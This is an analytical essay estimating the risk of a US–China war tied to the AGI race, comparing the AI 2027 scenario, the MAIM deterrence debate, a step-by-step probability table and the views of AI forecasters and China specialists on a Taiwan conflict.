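The story's detail also makes it less likely to come true as written. In *My AI Opinions*, published on 11 June 2026, Alexander recalls giving only about a 20% chance that AI would progress as fast as in the scenario. Suppose ten further details each have an 80% chance of being right if all the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story happens is then about 2% (0.2 × 0.8^10). Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the scenario as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later.

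People often think an event is more likely when they are given details that explain how it comes about, because the details make it easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its event could happen only if the first group's did.

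The same caution applies to scenarios in which war does break out. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an alternative to *AI 2027*, China invades Taiwan in late 2026, the United States tries to stay out, and Taiwanese engineers destroy their own chip factory. In June, Polymarket's traders gave an invasion by the end of 2026 a 6% chance, and the full scenario is less likely than that because each added detail lowers its probability. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a larger conflict that combines a war over Taiwan with those in Ukraine and Iran.

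Some critics think *AI 2027* gives too little attention to wars that have nothing to do with AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that most AI forecasts assume any conflict with China would be largely about AI. It cites Manifold prices of about 22% for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030. Those play-money prices are probably too high. Metaculus and corrected Polymarket prices suggest an annual risk of 3% to 6.5%, which adds up to 8% to 17% from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027. A scenario without an invasion is still the best single guess, but it leaves out a substantial risk.

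Other readers argued that if the Chinese government believed the scenario, it would blockade Taiwan immediately, because nothing else could equalise access to chips in time. Kokotajlo and colleagues had anticipated such objections, writing that they had explored many other branches, were not particularly attached to this one, and wanted critics to write their own. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. The share of those that ended in war would be better evidence of their views than the published story, but the main text doesn't report it.

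### Would threats of sabotage make war more likely?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that if a country makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals will sabotage the effort through covert attacks on training runs or physical damage to data centres. They call this deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Even if they are right, the risk of war depends on what happens after the sabotage.

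*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr of RAND, argues that such threats would be ineffective and dangerous. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would therefore watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a misreading could start a war. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

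Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, had already replied to the earlier criticism. They agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. In their view, countries would be tempted to attack each other's AI projects with or without a deterrence framework, but clear steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would make those temptations less dangerous. They also think fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond gradually.

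Whether threats of sabotage reduce the risk of war depends on how many attempts to monopolize superintelligence they deter and how often they cause a war through a false alarm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without the threats there is a 50% chance that a country makes such an attempt, and one attempt in ten leads to war. The risk of war is then 5%. If the threats reduce the chance of an attempt to 20%, this part of the risk falls to 2%. But the threats could also lead to war through a false alarm in the 80% of cases where no country makes an attempt. If the chance of war in those cases is above 3.75%, the threats increase the total risk. Neither side estimates how common such false alarms would be, and Mazarr also doubts that the threats would deter many attempts.

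The two sides disagree about the effect of protecting data centres. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that nobody can expect a first strike to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could see heavy hardening as a drastic escalation, because it would suggest that the country planned to race ahead despite their objections. If a government moves its data centres underground, forecasters therefore can't assume that the risk of war has fallen.

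Frelinger and Mueller are closer to Mazarr's position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026). They warn that an all-out race could be dangerous if countries expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

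The paper's summary gives no probability of war. Frelinger and Mueller apparently consider the danger large enough to plan for and think that policy can reduce it, but that does not mean they consider war likely. A 2% risk of a war with millions of deaths would justify a great deal of planning. Their warning is therefore compatible with RAND's study of preventive attack, which concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

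### Turning a conditional claim into a probability

Hendrycks and Khoja also write that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not adopt cooperative measures. That doesn't mean they consider war certain, since either condition may fail and the escalation could stop at cyberattacks.

A reader can estimate the risk of war from a claim like this by multiplying the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The table does this for a US–China war before 2035 that begins with a Chinese attack on an American superintelligence project. Three of the probabilities come from Delaney's analysis of MAIM. The others are assumptions, each with a low, middle and high value.

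| Step | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country comes close to superintelligence before 2035 | Assumed | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| That country is the United States, with no close rival | Assumed | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power | Delaney | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | Delaney | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The United States does not back down | Delaney | 40% | 40% | 40% |
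| Direct fighting kills at least 1,000 people | Assumed | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **War by this path** | | **0.04%** | **0.7%** | **5.4%** |

The highest result is more than 100 times the lowest, although all three columns use the same figures from Delaney. The difference comes from the assumptions he did not supply, none of which would look absurd in an essay.

If China were certain to expect disaster and to attack whenever the United States came close to superintelligence alone, the 70% and 60% would both become 100%, and the middle estimate would rise only from 0.7% to 1.6%. Someone can therefore accept the conditional claim completely and still think that a war of this kind is unlikely before 2035.

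The calculation could also overstate the risk, because the steps affect each other. Delaney points out that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response, so attacks would be rarest when they would be most likely to lead to war. Mazarr's account of current Chinese opinion also casts doubt on the 70%. He writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Replacing the 70% with 20% would lower the middle estimate to 0.2%. However, Delaney's 70% depends on China becoming much more aware in the coming years of what AI can do, so the two views may be compatible.

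The risk could also be higher, because this is only one path to war. The United States might attack a Chinese project, or China might invade Taiwan for other reasons. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun, but they would then escalate an existing war rather than start one. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A complete estimate would add up the chances of war starting in each of these ways, counting each war only once.

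### Figures from AI forecasters

Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives more than 20 probabilities, but none for a US–China war. The closest is a 5% chance that humanity would destroy itself with nuclear weapons during a 30-year pause in AI development. Alexander calls this one of several "fake numbers", which he uses to show that a pause would have its own risks.

A 5% risk over 30 years is about 0.17% a year. Nuclear experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave only 0.11% a year to a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, and Alexander's wording suggests something worse. A nuclear war that destructive would almost certainly involve at least two great powers, so his estimate implies at least a 5% chance of a nuclear war between great powers during the pause. If only one in three such wars would be that destructive, the implied chance would be 15%.

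This figure leaves out the danger most specific to the transition, because a pause would suspend the race. Elsewhere in the post, Alexander writes that countries about to lose the race might be tempted to use nuclear weapons against those about to win. He includes this in a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some way other than AI eliminating it, given that the first AIs capable of eliminating humanity do not do so. The 30% also covers partly misaligned AI, oppressive regimes and engineered diseases, so it is impossible to tell how much of it is due to war.

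Alexander's AGI dates aren't evidence about war either. He gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, but according to a footnote, his timelines are conditional on there being no nuclear war or similar catastrophe. This condition doesn't show that he expects peace, and removing it would probably change the date very little. For example, a 5% chance of a nuclear war that prevented AGI from arriving by 2034 would lower the overall chance of AGI by then from 50% to 47.5%.

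In an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026, Kokotajlo discussed five major problems with building superintelligence, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. World War III ranks in the middle, because he thinks the balance of power could swing wildly towards whichever country gets superintelligence first. He is more concerned about concentration of power and about losing control of AI, which he considers more likely than not under current conditions. The ranking doesn't imply a probability of war, because it presumably reflects how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

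His expected dates do affect the risk of war before AI takes off. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. At the 1.8% annual hazard implied by Metaculus, the chance of a US–China war between the interview and then is about 4%. The chance is about 13% over the eight years from mid-2026 to mid-2034, which is close to Alexander's median date for AGI. The two dates are for different milestones, and neither man has endorsed the 1.8% hazard.

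Kokotajlo's team has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lawfare describes its method as "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by imagining in detail how it would work. To prevent war if the agreement breaks down, each country would build new data centres where the other could destroy them without killing anyone, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

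*AI 2040* presents peace as a goal rather than a prediction. It gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. These figures imply a 4–17% chance that such a plan is adopted and avoids total catastrophe. The 15% doesn't show how much of the danger comes from war, and it excludes any US–China war that kills thousands of people but stops short of total catastrophe.

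## Do AI analysts and China specialists disagree, and why?

AI analysts and China specialists have different ideas about what would start a war between the United States and China. It is unclear whether they also disagree about how likely one is, because hardly anyone in either group has estimated the probability of the same event over the same period.

### Is there a gap?

Specialists on China and Taiwan rarely publish probabilities. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024), a report for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, reviews forecasts and scenarios published between 2013 and 2023. Its overview of 20 works summarizes their forecasts in phrases such as "highly unlikely" and "daily growing", with no percentages. The report concludes that experts think China could credibly start a conflict, but not that it will, and that they rate the overall risk of war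 as low. Burdette and Demelash also describe the probability of a preventive war over AGI as "low".

Only one pair of estimates is close to comparable, and the China specialist's is higher. Joel McGuire, who studied how a war over Taiwan would affect the risks from AI, put the chance of a Chinese invasion within ten years at 25%. Matt Pottinger, a China specialist and former White House security official, put it at more than 50% in 2023, as von Sydow reports.

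Specialists can also sound calmer in words than in numbers. In a 2023 survey of about 350 international relations scholars, most of them not China specialists, only 6% said they expected China to use force against Taiwan within a year, but the median estimate of the probability was 10–19%. Repeated every year, that would mean a 65–88% chance over ten years. Many respondents probably chose a low bracket without working out what it implied.

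Some of the most alarming forecasts came from the defence world. Admiral Mike Gilday said in 2022 that an invasion of Taiwan could come that year or the next, and General Mike Minihan wrote in a leaked memo that he had a gut feeling the United States would be at war with China in 2025. Both dates passed without a war. The scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro predicted in 2022 that some use of force was certain by 2027.

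These examples don't show that AI analysts see a higher risk than China specialists do, but the two groups differ more clearly in their reasons. The works in the Swedish review mostly attribute the danger to China's military build-up and its rivalry with the United States, and they disagree about Xi's intentions. AI is not among the main risk factors, although only one year of the period the review covers came after ChatGPT's release.

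### Why many specialists expect China to wait

Much of the specialists' recent confidence comes from the purge of Chinese commanders. The Taipei Times reported in March that CSIS had counted more than 100 senior officers removed or missing since 2022. The Central Military Commission, which would decide on an invasion, has only two members left, Xi and one general, according to Hõbepappel (2026), writing for an Estonian think tank. The party is not expected to choose a full new commission until its congress in late 2027.

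The China analyst Amanda Hsiao concludes that China's leadership has in effect set aside an invasion for at least two years. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* lists her judgment under March 2026. The Strategist's *Xi’s military purge probably cuts imminent Taiwan war risk. Probably* gives one reason for this view, which is that if Xi dismissed his generals because corruption had made the army unreliable, he should also be less confident that an attack would succeed.

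Others think the purge only postpones the danger. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told reporters that the purge weakens the threat to Taiwan in the short term but strengthens it in the long term, because the army will end up more loyal and less corrupt (Taipei Times). The Washington Examiner's *China military purge increases medium-term Taiwan threat* puts the higher risk in 2027–2030. The Swedish research institute ISDP (2026) warns that newly promoted officers may favour loyalty and assertiveness, which would make miscalculation more likely.

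In TaiwanPlus' *How Xi's PLA Purge Shows His Focus on Taiwan*, Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, sees the purge as a sign that Xi is intensely focused on preparing for Taiwan. But in *How secure is Taiwan?*, Czin and Hass (2026) judged a full-scale invasion unlikely by 2027, because Xi still has to rebuild his high command and is probably waiting for Taiwan's 2028 elections.

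A landing would be dangerous for China's leaders even if all the military's top posts were filled. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, points to the risk of nuclear escalation and the political damage from heavy casualties in a population that is shrinking after decades of the one-child policy. A failed invasion could also end Xi's chance of unification. Scenario writers in the Swedish review doubted that China could both occupy Taiwan and defeat an American intervention.

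Such military judgments can go out of date quickly. In 2016, two scholars said categorically that China could not yet blockade Taiwan. In 2017, Ian Easton called invasion Beijing's least likely option, but by 2022 he was worried by how fast China's military was improving.

The economic argument against war is that it would halt China's trade with the West and bring heavy sanctions. That seems right, but von Sydow found little discussion of how Chinese leaders weigh those losses against what they hope to gain. The size of the losses is a reason they might hesitate, but it doesn't establish that they would.

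Many specialists expect China to keep using pressure short of war. Freymann (2026), in *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, imagines a crisis that begins with a customs quarantine rather than missiles. The Strategist's *Xi's Taiwan scorecard* (2026) predicted in January that China would continue its existing coercion in 2026 but would not attempt a blockade or an invasion. Its author made a similar prediction for 2025, which proved right.

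A preference for coercion doesn't rule out a great-power war. The Swedish review describes a RAND scenario in which China imposes only a quarantine of Taiwan, betting that the United States will stay out. RAND found that trying to protect Taiwan could quickly push the United States and its allies to escalate.

Fear of American intervention may be China's most important reason to delay military action against Taiwan. The Economist Intelligence Unit called it the biggest deterrent in May, according to Improve the News. Local News 8's *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies also expect Beijing to consider its army's readiness and Taiwan's politics.

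Yun Sun of the Stimson Center thinks this deterrent is weakening. According to the Taipei Times, she argues that recent American strategy documents and the capture of Venezuela's president suggest Washington now cares more about the Western hemisphere. China could conclude it had an opportunity in 2026. In Foreign Affairs, however, Sun writes that she finds an attack in 2027 hard to imagine, because the party puts stability first in a congress year.

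After the May summit, one Trump adviser also saw a "much higher likelihood" that Taiwan would be "on the table" within five years, according to *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (Kapper, 2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute wrote in July that the summit and other high-level visits had raised doubts about whether American policy would continue.

*Why China Waits* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) disputes that a takeover is imminent and describes Beijing as pursuing a long-term strategy. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss warned in the same magazine in 2023 that alarm about an invasion could become self-fulfilling.

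If Beijing is most likely to invade when it expects the United States to stay out, the United States is less likely to intervene when China does invade than it would be at other times. A forecaster who accepts the specialists' argument should allow for this before multiplying the probability of an invasion by the probability of American intervention.

### Two forecasts from Beijing

Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, expects intense US–China competition up to 2035 but little risk of direct war. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Jia and Yan, 2026) gives two of his reasons. As China's forces catch up with America's, each side will have more to fear from a war. Rivals of similar strength also tend to adopt similar strategies, so they are less likely to misread each other. Yan points out that the United States and the Soviet Union were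 closer to war early in the Cold War than after they reached a rough balance.

The Swedish review draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend because it treats China's growing strength as the main source of danger. Both views could be right if the risk rises while China is catching up and falls once it has caught up. In that case, Yan's forecast for 2035 would do little to reassure someone who expects AGI in 2028. Yan himself thinks the present gap in power encourages Trump to use economic threats that could escalate into military conflict.

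Yan reviewed his earlier predictions for the years up to 2023 and found 82.3% of them accurate. That figure can't be compared with a Brier score, because it doesn't show how confident he was in each prediction or how difficult the predictions were. For example, someone who predicted every year since 1953 that no great-power war would begin would have been right every time.

The other forecast is the 2026 risk report from Tsinghua's security centre, CISS. It ranks the Taiwan Strait as the top risk, based on probability, severity, controllability and links to other risks. CISS is most worried that moves towards independence in Taiwan, American arms sales and Japanese involvement will reinforce each other.

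By contrast, former forecasters from the US National Intelligence Council left China and Taiwan out of the Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks* for 2026. They thought tensions were unlikely to rise that far after a Trump–Xi summit. The two lists suggest that the experts in Beijing were paying more attention to the danger, though the two groups didn't necessarily disagree about the probability of war.

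### What would AGI change?

AI analysts who fear a war over AGI usually assume that AGI will arrive soon, that it will give the leading country a decisive advantage, and that governments will come to believe both claims. Kreps and colleagues examine these assumptions in their essays and reach very different conclusions.

Miles Brundage, who has the shortest timeline, argues that the usual reasons to doubt a state would strike first are weaker for AI. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after long investment in diplomacy and military contacts, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage considers an international crisis the likely default outcome, but this is not a forecast of great-power war, because the crises he describes include bioterrorism and the loss of control over an AI system.

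James Fearon rejects the idea of a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. Now it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, explosive economic growth from AGI would not let either the United States or China conquer the other.

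This argument doesn't apply to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon acknowledges that if China got AGI first, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they advance. But even without an attack on a data centre, AGI could affect the risk of a US–China war over Taiwan, which China specialists already worry about.

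Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, separates having a motive for war from deciding to fight. Even if the AI race makes a government fearful, it will attack only if deterrence also fails, meaning its leaders conclude that the gains would outweigh the losses. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks it would take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces.

Mueller also suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then exploit American research. That strategy would make spying on American laboratories a priority and attacking them counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

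Sarah Kreps worries most about the uncertain period before AGI, which she compares with 1945–62, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Yan makes a similar argument about the early Cold War. Kreps hopes governments will observe each other's progress, but in the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this may be difficult. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking what a rival is doing could require access to its military and commercial secrets.

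The contributors therefore disagree about the danger at least as much as AI analysts and China specialists do.

### Testing the explanations

AI analysts and China specialists mostly discuss different events and periods, which probably explains much of their apparent disagreement. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre in 2031, a specialist who had predicted that China would not invade Taiwan would still be right. To test this explanation, researchers could ask both groups to estimate the chance that US–China fighting will kill at least 1,000 people in a single year before 2035. If their answers still differed greatly, the difference in events and periods could not be the main cause.

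The period a forecast covers can make a large difference. Suppose the annual risk of an invasion is otherwise 4.5%, within the range suggested by crowd forecasts, but Hsiao is right that there is no risk for two years from March 2026. Her correction lowers the chance of an invasion by the end of 2028 from 12% to 3%, but the chance by the end of 2034 only from 33% to 27%. A specialist who calls an invasion unlikely before 2029 and an AI analyst who worries about 2034 could therefore agree on the risk in each year. Year-by-year forecasts would show whether they do. Yan's forecast is some evidence against this explanation, because he looks as far ahead as many AI analysts and still considers war unlikely.

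Disagreement about when AGI will arrive is a weaker explanation. Brundage expects it earliest and is very worried, while Mueller expects it later and is more reassuring. But Kreps, who expects a much longer wait than Brundage, thinks the wait itself would be dangerous. Fearon writes that his argument doesn't depend critically on the date, although he accepts that governments might panic more if AGI came soon. A survey could test this explanation by asking China specialists how likely war would be if AGI arrived by 2030. If they still gave a much lower figure than AI analysts, the disagreement would be about AGI's effects rather than its timing.

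The Swedish review gives little support to the idea that China specialists start from the history of war, the outside view, while AI analysts reason from the details of an unprecedented technology. None of the forecasts it covers started from a base rate, and arguments about purged generals and Taiwan's elections also rely on the details of one case. Von Sydow defends the specialists with an argument AI analysts often use, that the event may be too unprecedented for historical data to help. The outside-view explanation would be more plausible if specialists, when asked to justify a number, mostly cited how rarely past crises had led to war.

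People may also choose their field because of what they already believe. Someone who thinks AGI is near and dangerous has a good reason to work on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how people such as Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, moved into US technology policy. After ChatGPT's release, the belief that AGI was imminent and would give its owner lasting dominance became popular in American policy circles.

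That history is consistent with selection, as is the contrast between Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and Fearon, a scholar of war. But the same contrast would appear if Brundage knew more about AI and Fearon more about deterrence. Researchers could test for selection by asking students for their estimates before they specialise and again several years later. If future AI analysts and future China specialists gave similar answers at first, selection could not explain a later gap.

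Professional incentives are harder to assess because they don't all favor the same conclusion. The Wire China reports that American AI companies cite the race with China when they ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. That gives them a reason to exaggerate the competition, but not to say that racing could provoke a Chinese attack, since that would be an argument for slowing down.

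RAND's work on AGI has received money from funders concerned about AI risk, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Yet the collection includes Fearon's and Mueller's relatively reassuring essays, and RAND says its donors don't influence its findings. On the China side, military officers who warn of an invasion may want larger budgets, while academics who need access to China may prefer to sound calm. If the groups' estimates differed just as much in anonymous forecasts, public incentives would be a poor explanation for the disagreement.

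### Do Chinese leaders believe in a decisive advantage?

China's leaders would start a preventive war over AGI only if they believed that AGI was close, that an American lead would be lasting and intolerable, and that an attack could stop it. At a Washington event in 2025, the policy analyst Harry Krejsa asked why the American lead had not already destabilised relations, since one might expect Xi to find it nearly intolerable. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) answers that Chinese policymakers care much more about spreading AI through the economy in the near term than about AGI.

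Official documents mostly support that answer. China's 2017 AI plan mentions AGI only once, in passing, and its recent "AI+" initiative doesn't refer to it directly, according to the newsletter High Capacity. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech to the World AI Conference likewise contrasts his message with Western worries about existential risk from superintelligence.

But a policy document can leave out a subject that leaders consider important. The Chinese professor Gong Ke points out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* that the AI+ plan doesn't mention chips either. The government obviously cares about chips, so it may care about AGI too. Gong's explanation is that the plan is meant to get existing AI into wider use.

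Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes further, arguing that the Chinese party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary and is pursuing it alongside wider AI adoption. Part of its evidence is that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty, but he does not decide whether China goes to war. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* usefully considers the beliefs of policymakers, AI companies and investors separately.

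Chinese researchers are pursuing AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) report in *Wuhan’s AI Development* that leading state-funded institutes are exploring alternatives to large language models. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese work on AI that would learn by acting in the physical world. A government that expects this approach to succeed may not see an American lead in language models as decisive.

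The two Tsinghua forecasts also take advanced AI seriously without making the argument for preventive war. CISS says AI may approach recursive self-improvement, the ability to make itself better, during 2026. It treats this as a source of cyberattacks on banks and power grids, and warns that uncertainty about who launched them could lead to retaliation and escalation. Jia and Yan say AGI could cause a catastrophe as severe as a nuclear winter, but see this as a reason for the United States and China to agree on rules, as the superpowers did on nuclear proliferation.

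None of this shows that Chinese leaders currently hold all the beliefs the argument depends on. Their private views could be different, and a sudden American breakthrough could change them. Clearer evidence would be Chinese military writings about striking American AI facilities, or official warnings that China would not accept an American monopoly on AGI.

American leaders' beliefs may matter more than Chinese leaders' if Burdette and Demelash are right that the more likely attacker is a country protecting its own monopoly on AGI. The idea that AGI would give a country a decisive advantage seems to have spread further in Washington than in Beijing.
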